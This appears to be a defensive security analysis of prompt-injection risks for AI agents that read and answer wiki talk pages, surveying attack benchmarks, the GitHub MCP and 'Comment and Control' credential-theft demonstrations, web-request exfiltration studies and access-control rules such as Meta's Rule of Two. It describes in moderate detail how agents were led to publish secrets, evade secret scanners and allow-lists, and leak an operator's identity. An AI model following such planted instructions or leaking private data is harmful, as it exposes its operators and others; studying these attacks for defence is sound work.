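| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

The paper's abstract gives 38–51% as the share of reports that cited the planted text. That range comes from the last column of the results table, which excludes runs where the agent never retrieved the text. Across all runs, the attack succeeded 22–37% of the time. Triedman gave a similar success rate, 20–40%, to Indicator, a publication on digital investigations, and put the attacker's cost at about two cents per run.

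Longer planted text worked better, up to a point. In a test on one topic, about eight words put the invented name into 15–43% of the reports written with access to the text, and about 21 words raised the share to 50–100%. Burying the text in a full discussion weakened the attack but did not stop it. When the researchers added about 130 words to the end of complete Reddit threads, three per topic, the invented name still appeared in 18–31% of reports, although the addition made up less than 4% of what the agents had retrieved.

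The last column of the table is more relevant to an agent that answers its talk page. Research agents often missed the planted text because the search engine did not return the page, but a talk-page agent fetches the page on purpose, and an attacker can trigger that fetch with a notification.

The study is weaker evidence about Wikipedia than its subject suggests. Reddit supplied 54–71% of the user-written pages that the systems retrieved, while Wikipedia and four other sites together supplied less than 9%. The researchers did not test how long planted text would stay up before moderators removed it, which matters on a site with active patrollers. All three systems used GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model. The researchers could not run the attack on commercial products, which vary in their exposure. User-written pages made up 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research's reports, compared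 with 0.4% for OpenAI Deep Research.

The attack also differs from a hijack because the agent continues with its operator's task but trusts a bad source. Training a model to ignore commands in web pages would therefore not prevent it. TomWikiAssist may have been influenced in the same way, though harmlessly, when it took an article idea from Moltbook.

### Attack rates for current models

Developers now measure injection with public competitions as well as their own tests. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports on a competition run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security. Its 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3% of the time. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

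Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times since, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Developers use attacks from it to test new models. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with 1,810 of them and estimated how often at least one of 15 attempts in a scenario would succeed. Anthropic has reported the same kind of figure for its Claude models, and The Decoder summarised these figures when Claude Opus 5 was released.

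| Model | Scenarios in which at least one of 15 attempts succeeds | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% | The Decoder |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | The Decoder |

Both companies' newer models clearly do better than their older ones. Comparisons between the companies are less reliable, because the two may have used different sets of attacks and safeguards.

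In some in-house tests, almost all attacks failed. On OpenAI's automated test of indirect injection, the share of attacks that failed rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for GPT-6 Astra, or about one success in 480 attempts. For Claude Opus 5, The Decoder reported no successes in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.3%. In its summary of safety testing for Opus 5, Anthropic said that, among its tests of agents, resistance to prompt injection had improved the most.

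These gains weaken the case that models will inevitably follow planted instructions, but they do not show why the models improved. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra against an automated attacker, which may have taught the model to track where text comes from or to recognize a much wider range of attacks. Ye and colleagues' probes could help distinguish these explanations, but the team has not published results for models of this size.

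There are also signs that established tests have become too easy. PromptArmor, a security company, says that *FrontierBreach*, its benchmark of long office tasks, is the only known one with successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses, but a model that passes every other test and fails this one is still vulnerable. Gray Swan has organised a three-week contest with large prizes for attacks on production agent harnesses, the software that companies deploy around their models. Reflection, the developer of Beam, is one of its sponsors. Results from such attacks would be more useful to an operator than scores for a model alone, because the harness determines how a page reaches the model and which tools the model can call.

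TomWikiAssist published its operator's name without being attacked, so a low success rate for attacks does not show that an agent will avoid this kind of mistake. OpenAI tested for similar errors in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. Even with a policy that told it when to ask for approval, GPT-6 Astra disclosed data improperly in 4.5% of the tasks that tested for this, compared with 8.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This improvement is smaller than the one on deliberate injections.

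### What repeated attempts add up to

Anyone can comment on a talk page many times, so an attacker does not need a high success rate. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At 1% per attempt, this chance passes 50% at the 69th attempt and reaches about 63% after 100. At 0.21%, GPT-6 Astra's rate on OpenAI's automated test, it is about 19% after 100 attempts and about 88% after 1,000.

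Real attempts are not independent, so estimates that assume they are can be too high or too low. An average success rate of 1% may mean that every attack has a small chance, or that one attack in a hundred always works and the rest never do. In the second case, reposting a failed comment 100 times achieves nothing. GPT-6 Astra's 8.5% over 15 attempts is ambiguous in the same way. After 100 attempts, it would rise to about 45% if every scenario carried the same risk on every attempt, but would stay close to 8.5% if the successes all came from a few weak scenarios.

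The failed attempts on Fernando Irarrázaval's OpenClaw agent also show the limits of the formula. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that all 6,000 or so would fail would be practically zero. The success rate for those attackers and that agent must have been much lower, probably below 0.05%.

Attackers who learn from each attempt do better than the formula predicts. Talk pages help them learn because the agent's public replies show whether it noticed a request, which part it carried out and why it refused the rest. TomWikiAssist, for example, announced that the second stop string had no effect. An attacker can use such a reply to write a better comment, and other attackers can read the whole exchange in the page history.

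Suppose an attacker's success rate per attempt starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point after every ten replies, reaching 10% for the last ten of 100 attempts. The chance of at least one success is then about 99.7%, compared with 63% if the rate stayed at 1%.

Tests with persistent attackers support the same conclusion. In an independent evaluation of GPT-5.2 that VentureBeat described, the jailbreak success rate rose from 4.3% at baseline to 78.5% when attackers could continue over several turns. Ye and colleagues cite work in which adaptive attackers approached 100% success against models with near-perfect benchmark scores. Anthropic has tested its browser agent against an automated attacker that tries and combines techniques known to work. OpenAI, by contrast, tested GPT-6 Astra on a fixed set of early-2026 attacks from Gray Swan's competition, so the attacks did not change in response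 to the model's replies.

An attacker on a wiki faces a limit that most tests lack. Comments are public, so an editor who notices a series of strange requests can remove them and ask an administrator to block the account. But a single comment may give the attacker many attempts. TomWikiAssist, for example, fetched its talk page on a schedule. Because a model's output can vary from run to run, a planted comment that failed in the morning could succeed in the afternoon without further work by its author.

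## How a public reply carries private data out

The value of a successful attack depends on what the model can reach. On a personal computer, that may be most of the operator's files. An OpenClaw agent, for example, can run programs on the host machine, according to *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026).

### What the agent may hold

Some private data is already in the agent's context when it reads a comment, so a careless reply is enough to leak it. The agent has to fetch any other private data with a tool first.

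| Private data | How it comes within the model's reach |
|---|---|
| System instructions | The software puts them in the context at the start of each turn |
| Operator's identity | Background notes, an email address, or a folder path containing the operator's name |
| Memory from other tasks | Notes and old transcripts that the software loads or the agent can search |
| Wiki login | A settings file or an environment variable |
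| API keys | A settings file, an environment variable, or the memory of a running program |
| Personal files | A tool that opens files or runs commands |
| Email | A connected mailbox, or a browser in which the operator is logged in |

An API key is a password that one program uses to access another's service, such as the language model. An environment variable is a value that the system gives a program when the program starts.

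Credentials are often easy for an agent to find. *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (2026), a security analysis of OpenClaw, says that an agent that can read files may reach API tokens, database passwords and private keys for logging in to other computers. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) says credentials may also be in cache folders and process memory. Internet scans described in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) found over 900 OpenClaw installations that required no login and leaked API keys, access tokens and conversation histories. Those leaks did not depend on prompt injection, but the histories were in plain text files, which an agent with a file tool could read as easily as an intruder could.

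A wiki tool can log in without showing the password to the model, but this protects the password only if the agent's other tools cannot open the file that contains it.

Memory poses a different risk because the agent may mix up information from separate tasks. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) describes a user who asks for a summary of messages about a project. A manipulative passage in one message could lead the agent to include unrelated personal details or send the summary to more people than the user expected. Similarly, a talk-page agent could search its notes to explain an edit and include something from the operator's private work in its reply.

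*Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) found that users' security reports about OpenClaw commonly mentioned API keys, credentials, chats, configuration files and workspace data reaching unintended users, tools or services. One user complained that the agent had sent Discord and Instagram messages without permission.

Nothing can make a leaked name, salary or medical letter private again. The operator can cancel a leaked password or key, but someone may use it first to edit as the agent or run up a bill.

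### Why a public reply suits an attacker

McHugh lists several return channels, including web requests, email, posts on collaboration sites and links that a person clicks. An attacker who receives data by web request or email needs a server or mailbox, which takes some effort to set up and gives investigators something to trace. A public reply requires neither, because the wiki stores the data and shows it to anyone who opens the page. The page history identifies the account that asked the question but does not show who copied the answer.

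The operator also expects the agent to post replies, so a talk-page reply containing a password looks like all its other replies until someone reads the text. By contrast, if an agent that corrects articles uploads a file to an unknown server, the upload stands out in its logs.

Anyone can collect the data from a public reply, including people who had no part in the attack, which makes the leak worse for the operator. The attacker also risks editors noticing the reply and investigating, though this may not matter to an attacker who has already copied a password.

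Private data in a reply stays in the page history after the reply is deleted, and other sites may have copied it. For instance, TomWikiAssist's article on Long Bets remained available in archives after editors redirected it, according to The Wikipedian. Administrators can hide the old version, but they have no control over such copies.

Many operators would try to prevent leaks with a destination allow-list, a list of the only places the agent may send data. This can block an upload to an attacker's server, but the wiki has to be on the list for the agent to reply at all. A reply containing private data would therefore pass the check, because a permitted tool would be sending text to a permitted address. Stopping the leak would require examining the text itself or preventing the agent from obtaining the private data.

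### The GitHub MCP demonstration

The closest demonstrated attacks took place on GitHub. In May 2025 Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner, of the security company Invariant Labs, showed how a public comment could lead an agent to publish private data. Their target was the GitHub connector that Willison later used to illustrate the lethal trifecta. It uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes the attack, which went as follows:

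1. The researchers set up a GitHub account with a public repository, or project folder, for a simple Pacman game. The same account had several private repositories.
2. They filed an issue on the public repository, as any GitHub user could have done. It praised the project and suggested giving its author more recognition.
3. Acting as the account's owner, they asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the repository's open issues.
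4. The agent read the planted issue and followed its instructions to collect information from the private repositories.
5. The agent put this information in a pull request on the public repository, where anyone could read it.

The pull request revealed the names of private projects, along with the owner's salary and plan to move to South America. The request in the issue was relevant to the project, and the agent used only tools it had permission to use.

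By default, Claude Desktop asked the user to confirm each tool call, but Invariant Labs noted that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop checking individual actions. An owner who confirmed each step could have noticed the agent opening private repositories, although the first step, reading the issues, was what the owner had requested.

Invariant Labs argued that GitHub could not solve the problem by patching the connector, because the connector's code was working as intended. In its view, the weakness was letting one agent read strangers' text and private repositories in the same session. Invariant Labs sells software that scans for such combinations, so it has a commercial interest in this diagnosis, but the demonstration supports it. The researchers did not report how often the attack succeeded.

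In August 2025, GitHub's connector began scanning tool calls involving public repositories for credentials (GitHub, 2025). This may catch an API key, but a salary or a plan to move abroad has no recognisable format.

### Comment and Control

In April 2026 the security researcher Aonan Guan disclosed a related group of attacks that extracted credentials. *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) calls them "Comment and Control", a pun on "command and control", the system through which an attacker directs hijacked computers. In these attacks, the attacker sends instructions and receives results entirely through GitHub.

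The agents ran on GitHub Actions, a service that starts automated jobs, or workflows, when something happens in a repository. To let an agent do its work, maintainers give the workflow secrets such as the API key for the model and a token for changing the repository. Guan showed that outsiders could obtain these secrets from three agents:

| Agent | Where the attacker wrote | Secrets obtained | Where the agent published them |
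|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | Title of a pull request | Anthropic API key and GitHub token | Comment on the pull request, and the workflow's log |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | Title and comments of an issue | Gemini API key | Public comment on the issue |
| GitHub Copilot Agent | Hidden comment in an issue | Three GitHub and Copilot tokens and a one-time job code | File in a new pull request |

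Anthropic's tool inserted the pull request's title directly into the prompt and did not limit the agent's tools. The planted title led the agent to list the programs running on the machine and their environment variables, which included the keys. The agent reported the result as a security finding, and the tool posted it as a comment. The log also held a copy, which an attacker could read without leaving a visible sign in the discussion.

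The Gemini attack began with an issue and continued through a series of comments until the agent posted its own API key. *Comment and Control*, a longer academic paper by Neil Fendley, Zhengyu Liu and others, including Guan (2026), analyses a Gemini attack in more detail. In that attack, the prompt labelled the outsider's text as untrusted, and the software allowed only a short list of commands. The successful comment looked like a bug report and asked the agent to gather diagnostic information, without ever asking for a secret. The permitted commands could read the keys because the program that ran the agent still held them in memory.

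Copilot had stronger protection. GitHub removed credentials from the environment of the commands the agent ran, scanned its changes for secrets, and restricted its network connections to an allow-list. Guan bypassed all three. The agent retrieved the credentials from other programs on the machine that still had them, then encoded them so that the scanner did not detect them. GitHub itself was on the allow-list, so the agent could publish the encoded file in a pull request. The attack is direct evidence that an allow-list does not prevent a leak through a site where the agent is supposed to post.

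The Copilot attack also required a maintainer to assign the issue to the agent. GitHub hid the planted passage when it displayed the issue, so the maintainer saw only a normal request.

All three companies confirmed the findings and paid Guan's team rewards of $100 to $1,337, but their fixes were limited. Anthropic rated the flaw critical, blocked the command used in the demonstration and updated its documentation. Guan pointed out that another command could obtain the same data. Fendley and colleagues described the Gemini flaw as fixed, but Guan told SecurityWeek that Google had added warnings to the system prompt and left the agent's tools unchanged (*Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*). GitHub called the Copilot problem a known architectural limitation and said it was looking for ways to restrict access further. Lyons (2026) reported in *Agents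 hooked into GitHub can steal creds* that none of the vendors had published a security advisory as of 15 April.

An outsider could attack only some of the repositories that used these tools, because GitHub by default withholds secrets from workflows started by a pull request from a fork, which is an outsider's copy of the repository. Some maintainers override this default. To find out how many workflows were exposed, Fendley and colleagues built a program that traces how an outsider's text can reach an agent and then writes and refines attacks. In a collection of 112,568 GitHub workflows, it identified 4,174 (3.7%) that an attacker could hijack. The share among workflows that use an agent must be higher, since the collection also included workflows that don't.

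The researchers ran the attacks on copies of the workflows in private repositories with artificial secrets. For credential theft, they counted an attack as successful only if the secret appeared somewhere an attacker could read it, such as a comment, a commit or a workflow's output. This test is stricter than checking whether the model complied with a harmful request.

Knowing how the agent was set up made a large difference. The researchers tested their program and two general methods of attacking models on two GitHub tools that restricted the agent's commands. The general methods failed to extract data in all six combinations of tool and model. The researchers' program, which had analysed the prompt and the permitted commands, succeeded in all six after an average of 2.3 to 6.0 rounds of refinement.

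### Private email in a public comment

An agent can also carry data from one website to another. *IdentityMesh* (Lanyado, Dror and Oxenberg, 2025), by researchers at Lasso Security, describes an attack on Comet, a browser with a built-in AI agent. A GitHub issue contained instructions, disguised as troubleshooting steps, for the agent to open the user's Gmail, copy the latest email into a public comment and mark the issue as resolved. The agent needed no password because the user was already logged in to both sites.

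In another scenario, the attacker filled in a company's public contact form. An employee's agent processed the resulting support ticket, gathered information from the company's internal documents and chats, and published it in a GitHub issue. The attacker never had to write on GitHub. A talk-page agent with a mailbox could likewise receive an instruction by email and publish private data on the wiki. Editors who checked only the talk page might then find no suspicious comment.

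### Where the comparison with wikis holds

GitHub issues resemble talk pages in the most important respects. On both, an agent has to read strangers' messages to help them, and an attacker can succeed with either an instruction hidden from human readers or an ordinary request for information.

GitHub Actions puts a repository's credentials on the same machine as the agent, so an attacker can expect to find them there. A wiki does not run the agent or give it secrets. A talk-page agent runs wherever its operator chooses. It may have only a wiki login, or it may have access to years of personal correspondence that no GitHub workflow would contain.

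Guan's attacks relied on agents that could run commands, which a wiki agent may not be able to do. An agent that can only fetch and edit wiki pages cannot inspect other programs or open files. It could still reveal its system instructions or its notes about the operator, much as TomWikiAssist revealed its operator's name when asked a simple question.

An attacker on GitHub can often read a workflow's code and learn how it builds the prompt. The operator of a wiki agent usually keeps its configuration private, which should make attacks harder to tailor. This secrecy protects less if the agent runs on open-source software or answers questions about its tools.

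Timing is a smaller difference. A GitHub workflow can start as soon as someone files an issue. OpenClaw's scheduler runs the agent's recurring tasks every 30 minutes by default, according to *Form Without Function* (2026), a study of agents on Moltbook. If an operator added a talk-page check to those tasks, the agent could read and act on a planted comment within half an hour.

The GitHub cases therefore show that an agent can publish private data in response to a public comment, but not how often this would happen on a wiki. The researchers used accounts and repositories they had set up for testing, so these are demonstrations rather than thefts from real users.

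### Edit summaries, links and email

An agent can leak private data on a wiki outside the visible reply. An edit summary is long enough to hold an API key, and readers of the talk page see the summary only if they open the page history. An agent could also save private text to the page and remove it in the next edit, leaving it only in the history.

A link can carry data in its address, for example as a long code after a question mark. If the agent posts such a link on a talk page, the attacker can read the code there without anyone clicking the link. The link only makes the data less noticeable, since long addresses are common and few editors examine them closely. In a private chat, the attacker cannot see the link, so the attack works only if the user clicks it or the software loads it automatically.

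Email sent through the wiki leaves no public copy, so an attacker who wants to avoid editors' attention could try to continue the conversation there. If TomWikiAssist had answered the email about its operator, it could have disclosed his identity without other editors knowing. On Wikipedia, emailing another user also reveals the sender's email address.

### Web requests and *Silent Egress*

An agent can leak private data without posting anything, because even a tool that only reads web pages can send data out. To fetch a page, the tool sends the page's address to a server, which can record it. An attacker could therefore tell the agent to fetch an address on the attacker's server with a private value added to the end.

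Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested this route at eBay in *Silent Egress*. When someone mentions a link, many assistants automatically fetch a preview that includes the page's title and description. The researchers placed instructions in that text. On a wiki, the only suspicious part of the attacker's comment could then be a link to a page that appeared relevant.

The test agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, and had artificial secrets in its context. Its only task was to summarise a web page. The researchers planted an instruction in the page's title, description, body or link text, and delivered the page either directly or through a series of redirects. The instruction told the agent either to send a secret in one request or to split it into four parts. The researchers ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, or 480 runs in total.

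The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 runs (88%), but in none of the 120 control runs with harmless pages. In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's final answer looked normal and contained no private data, so a person or filter checking only the answer would have missed the leak.

Splitting the secret into four parts made each request look less suspicious but made the attack less reliable. The agent contacted the server in 99% of runs when it had to send the whole secret at once, and in 77% when it had to split it. The 77% figure overstates how often splitting worked, because a run counted even if the agent made only one request, and an attacker needs all four parts.

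Sensitive data appeared in the first request in 96.7% of runs without splitting and 26.3% of runs with it. The paper also reports that, with splitting, sensitive data appeared somewhere in the first three requests in 15.8% of runs. The first three requests include the first, so either one of the two figures for splitting is wrong or they are defined differently.

The overall success rate is weak evidence about other agents, because the researchers deliberately made the attack easy by putting the secrets in the context, using a minimal system prompt and explaining the tool format clearly. Lan and colleagues suggest that larger models might be even more vulnerable, because they follow instructions and use tools more reliably.

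Results from other models support this only in part. Rall, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration*, planted invisible text in a blog post that told an agent to look up a company secret and include it in a web address. They tried many versions of the instruction once on each model. The attack succeeded 72.4% of the time against Grok 4 but never against gpt-oss-120b or GPT-5 nano. The larger Qwen3-235B leaked the secret more often than Qwen3-32B (28.3% compared with 8.2%). The developer's training seems to matter more than size alone, and a newer model may do better than any of these.

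Web requests are the main route that an allow-list can close, and Lan and colleagues' allow-list blocked every request to an outside server. Data can still get out through a permitted site that forwards requests. McHugh describes EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot in which a permitted Microsoft Teams address passed the data on to the attacker.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent called FernBot corrects dates in wiki articles about plants. It runs on its operator's laptop and has one tool for reading and editing the wiki and another for opening files. It cannot run commands, and its allow-list allows connections only to the wiki and its model provider.

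A user writes on FernBot's talk page that the account seems to lack bot approval, offers to fill in the approval form, and asks FernBot to post its configuration details. The request is plausible, since IBTimes UK reported that editors asked TomWikiAssist about its missing approval on its talk page.

1. The wiki sends a notification, and FernBot's software starts a new turn. The context already contains the operator's instructions and some notes about earlier tasks.
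2. The model reads the comment and decides to help, since approval would allow FernBot to continue its work. It asks the file tool to open the settings file.
3. The software adds the whole file to the context, including lines that have nothing to do with approval.
4. The model writes a polite reply with a list of settings, and the wiki tool saves it. The allow-list permits the edit.
5. The user copies the reply. Anyone else who opens the page can do the same.

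The settings file might contain the following:

| Setting | Relevant to approval? | What a stranger could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Task and editing schedule | Yes | Check whether FernBot does what it claims |
| Name of the model and software | Possibly | Look for attacks known to work on them |
| Folder path containing the operator's surname | No | Try to identify the operator |
| Address of the agent's mailbox | No | Send it instructions that editors cannot see |
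| Wiki password | No | Edit as FernBot |
| API key | No | Use the model at the operator's expense |

A well-trained model would probably recognise the password and API key and leave them out. It might still include the folder path and the mailbox address, which look like harmless technical details. The mailbox address would let the attacker continue in private.

The comment contains no command to ignore earlier instructions and does not mention a password, so a filter for typical attacks would have little to detect. The bug report that extracted Gemini's API key was similar in this respect.

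FernBot's log would show a notification, a file being opened and an edit to its own talk page. If FernBot opens its settings file regularly, none of these events would look unusual, and the operator would discover the leak only by reading the reply.

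## What restricting talk-page access prevents and what it leaves open

A leak like FernBot's requires private data that the agent can reach, an injection that succeeds, and an open return channel. Restricting talk-page access is meant to close that channel. An agent that cannot save edits to a talk page cannot publish a password there, even if an attacker has completely hijacked it.

Removing an agent's write access to talk pages closes one channel for sending data back to an attacker, but the agent keeps its private data and its other tools, and the model is no harder to hijack. A hostile comment can still lead the agent to damage an article or send data to a web server.

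Removing read access stops the injection earlier, because a model cannot follow a comment it never receives. This protects against damaging edits and stop strings as well as leaks. The agent remains exposed to hostile text in articles and on websites.

A wiki administrator can stop an agent's account from writing but cannot stop the agent from reading, because anyone can read a public wiki without logging in. Only the agent's operator can stop it from reading a talk page, by configuring its software not to fetch the page. The software also has to block the page's history, diffs and archives, and copies on other sites, since these contain the same comments.

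### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) applies the same reasoning to agents in general. Under the rule, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a single session:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally. Changing state means making a lasting change, such as saving a file or an edit.

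A session here is a stretch of work that begins with a fresh context. If a task requires all three properties in one session, a person or some other reliable check must supervise the agent.

The rule builds on the lethal trifecta and on a similarly named policy for Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. The trifecta covers only leaks, but an agent with no secrets to reveal may still be able to break a server or vandalise a page. The rule's wording about sensitive systems and changes of state is meant to cover this harm too.

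Meta offers the rule as a stopgap until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. The rule's main advantage is that it doesn't depend on how well the model resists attacks. If the software gives the agent no way to post, an attacker can't make it post, however the injected instructions are worded.

Meta's main example is an assistant that manages a user's email. An attacker sends a spam message containing instructions to collect private messages and forward them to the attacker. The developer could prevent this by having the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, running it in a test environment without real data, or letting it send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

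On a talk page, the operator could show the agent only comments from chosen accounts, run it on a machine that holds nothing private, or stop it from posting without approval. The software would have to use the page history to select comments by author, because a commenter can forge a signature. Meta describes a similar filter for an agent that writes code inside a company. The software checks who wrote each piece of data before the agent sees it.

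In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison objected to Meta's diagram of the rule, which marked one combination as "safe": an agent that reads untrusted text and can change state, but has no access to private data or sensitive systems. Such an agent can still cause harm. Meta changed the label to "lower risk", and one of the rule's authors explained that the rule was a minimum standard. In that author's view, an agent without access to sensitive systems should be able to change only things that don't matter to its user's security.

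This reply does not solve the problem for a wiki. An agent that has only a wiki account and runs on a machine with no private files may pose little risk to its operator, but an attacker who hijacks it can use it to insert false statements into articles that other people rely on. The rule was meant mainly to protect the agent's user. An operator who also wanted to protect the wiki would have to treat the ability to edit articles as access to a sensitive system. By that standard, an agent that reads talk pages and edits articles has all three properties and requires supervision.

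Memory creates another gap because an agent might read a hostile comment in one session, save a note about it, and load the note in a later session that has access to private data. Each session could appear to follow the rule if the operator treated the note as trusted. The stop string on TomWikiAssist's page showed how long a comment can stay in an agent's stored context. Starting a new session therefore protects private data only if the software does not carry strangers' text into it.

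The rule is also hard to follow for the agents people most want. A talk-page agent that knows about its operator's work, reads questions and answers them has all three properties by design. Meta acknowledges that supervision can be disruptive or ineffective for agents that run in the background, and that a user may confirm a warning without reading it. It recommends using the rule alongside other security measures, such as giving an agent only the permissions it needs.

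### Five access arrangements

Operators can do more than leave a talk page fully open or close it. The table compares five arrangements for an agent that holds private data, receives wiki notifications, edits articles and fetches web pages. Only its talk-page access differs between rows.

| Talk-page access | Injection routes that remain | Return channels that remain | Work the agent can no longer do |
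|---|---|---|---|
| Read and write | Talk pages, notifications, articles, websites | Talk-page replies, article edits, web requests | None |
| Read only | Talk pages, notifications, articles, websites | Article edits, web requests | Answer questions, explain its edits, appeal a block |
| Write without reading | Notifications, articles, websites | Talk-page posts, article edits, web requests | Respond to comments, notice complaints |
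| Write after human approval | Talk pages, notifications, articles, websites | Replies approved by mistake, article edits, web requests | Reply when no reviewer is available |
| No access | Notifications, articles, websites | Article edits, web requests | Take part in discussions, notice complaints |

Notifications remain a route in every row because they can include a heading that a stranger wrote. Article edits, including their summaries, and web requests also remain in every row, so restricting talk-page access alone will not prevent all leaks.

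Read-only access to talk pages suits an agent that accepts corrections. An editor could report a wrong date there, and the agent could fix the article without replying. But removing this agent's ability to reply does little to prevent leaks, because an attacker could post a comment requesting a "correction" that contains private data, then read the data in the article.

An agent can write on a talk page without reading it, because wiki software can add a new section without first loading the existing comments. An agent that posts notices about broken links could work this way. Comments on the page could no longer steer it, but an instruction hidden in an article or on a linked website could still cause it to post private data.

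Human approval is the only restriction in the table that still allows a real conversation. A reviewer can also recognise a salary or a surname in a draft, which a destination allow-list can't do. But this protection depends on the reviewer reading each draft closely, and someone who approves dozens of harmless replies a day may stop doing so.

The approval step must also cover everything that can send data out. Willison, in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, describes a May 2026 flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent for office work. The agent could email the user's own inbox without approval. When the user opened such a message, it could load images from an outside server, and the image addresses could carry private data to an attacker. A review tool that displays drafts the same way could leak their contents before the reviewer decides.

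### Why read-only agents can still leak

Willison argues that the only reliable way to prevent this class of attack is to remove one part of the trifecta, and that the ability to send data out is generally the easiest to remove. Several cases from 2026 show that even that ability is hard to remove, because tools for reading can also transmit data.

In one case, Anthropic restricted the web-fetching tool in its Claude chat service to prevent leaks. Claude could draw on memories of a user's earlier conversations, which an attacker could try to steal. The tool could open only addresses that the user had entered or that a web search had returned, so Claude could not build an address containing private data and then visit it.

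The researcher Ayush Paul found that the tool would also open links on pages it had already fetched. Paul made a website with a link for each letter of the alphabet and a false explanation of why an AI assistant had to spell out its user's details by following the links. Claude did so, and the order of its requests revealed the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on fetched pages.

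Claude never posted anything in this attack, and each request was an ordinary web page visit. If an agent's web tool follows links freely, a similar attack could begin with a link in a talk-page comment, and removing the agent's permission to write on the wiki would not prevent it.

Lists of permitted sites have failed in similar ways. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could contact only certain domains by default, but one was Anthropic's own API. PromptArmor gave the agent instructions to upload files there using an attacker's API key, which would put the files in the attacker's account. The email assistant Superhuman could load images from a Google domain that also hosts Google Forms. A form can save data included in a web address, so a request to load an image could write the contents of private emails into an attacker's form.

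The Superhuman case also shows that software may allow an agent to write even when the developer intended the agent to be "read only". In 2026, agents that reportedly had only read access to the internet wrote to public sites, including a wiki, according to Business Today (2026). Operators need to block edits in the software itself and check that the block works, because an injection may override an instruction telling the model not to post.

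Login details are a poor substitute for a limit on talk-page access. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take. A wiki password, for example, usually works for both articles and talk pages, so an operator who wants the agent to use only one of them needs a separate control. The simplest way to check a talk-page restriction is to try saving an edit to a test talk page with every tool the agent has, both logged in and logged out.

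### An illustrative estimate

The numbers in this example are invented to show how the parts of the argument fit together. They are not estimates of the risk to any real agent.

Suppose an agent reads 500 talk-page comments a month. Of these, 2% are hostile, and 1% of the hostile comments cause a leak when the agent can reply. The expected number of leaks is:

500 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.1 a month, or 1.2 a year

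If the operator removes write access to the talk page, and one attack in five could use another channel, such as a web request, the expected number of leaks falls from 1.2 to 0.24 a year (1.2 × 0.2). If the attacks are independent, the chance of at least one leak in a year falls from about 70% to about 21%.

The expected number of leaks falls by 80% regardless of how many comments arrive, how many are hostile or how often they succeed, because the percentage depends only on the share of attacks that could use another channel. This helps an operator, who can list the agent's tools but cannot easily find out how many comments are hostile. Closing the talk page would prevent nearly all leaks if it is the only way out, but very few if the agent has an unrestricted web tool or its own blog, since almost every attack may then have another channel.

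That share may also rise over time, because attackers who notice that the agent no longer replies can change their instructions to use a different channel. If four attacks in five could use another channel, the expected number of leaks would be 0.96 a year, only slightly below the original 1.2.

Repeated reading raises the risk. If the agent reads each comment ten times on a schedule, and each reading has an independent 1% chance of causing a leak, the estimate rises to about 11.5 leaks a year with write access and 2.3 without it, counting no more than one leak per comment.

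Averages like these are most useful for assessing crude attacks that people post widely and don't adapt. Willison writes that "in application security, 99% is a failing grade", because a determined attacker will look for the 1% that works. Such an attacker would look for any channel left open.

The estimate also covers only leaks. Removing write access to talk pages doesn't reduce how often the model follows a hostile comment, and some of those hijacks could damage articles instead. Removing the agent's private data would reduce the expected number of leaks to zero under any of these assumptions, but a hijacked agent could still damage articles.

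### A blocked agent's own talk page

After a default sitewide block, an agent's own talk page may be the only page it can still edit, and strangers can write there too. This exception is meant for people, and a contributor to a Wikimedia Phabricator discussion explained that it gives a blocked user "an avenue of appeal". A person appealing a block can usually recognise a suspicious question and knows what to keep private, but an agent may not. The exception lets the agent keep reading strangers' messages and publishing its answers after the block.

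The case for removing write access is therefore strongest after a block. The agent can no longer work on articles, so the wiki loses only its appeals and its answers to questions. The benefit is also greater than for an active agent, because revocation closes the last public page on the wiki where the account can post.

Wikipedia's rules do not clearly allow administrators to revoke talk-page access as a precaution. The blocking policy's grounds for revocation concern what a user has done, such as abusing the page or trying to expose someone's identity, not the risk that an account will leak data in future. An agent that had already published its operator's name would fit the policy better, since disclosing another person's private information is also a ground for a block.

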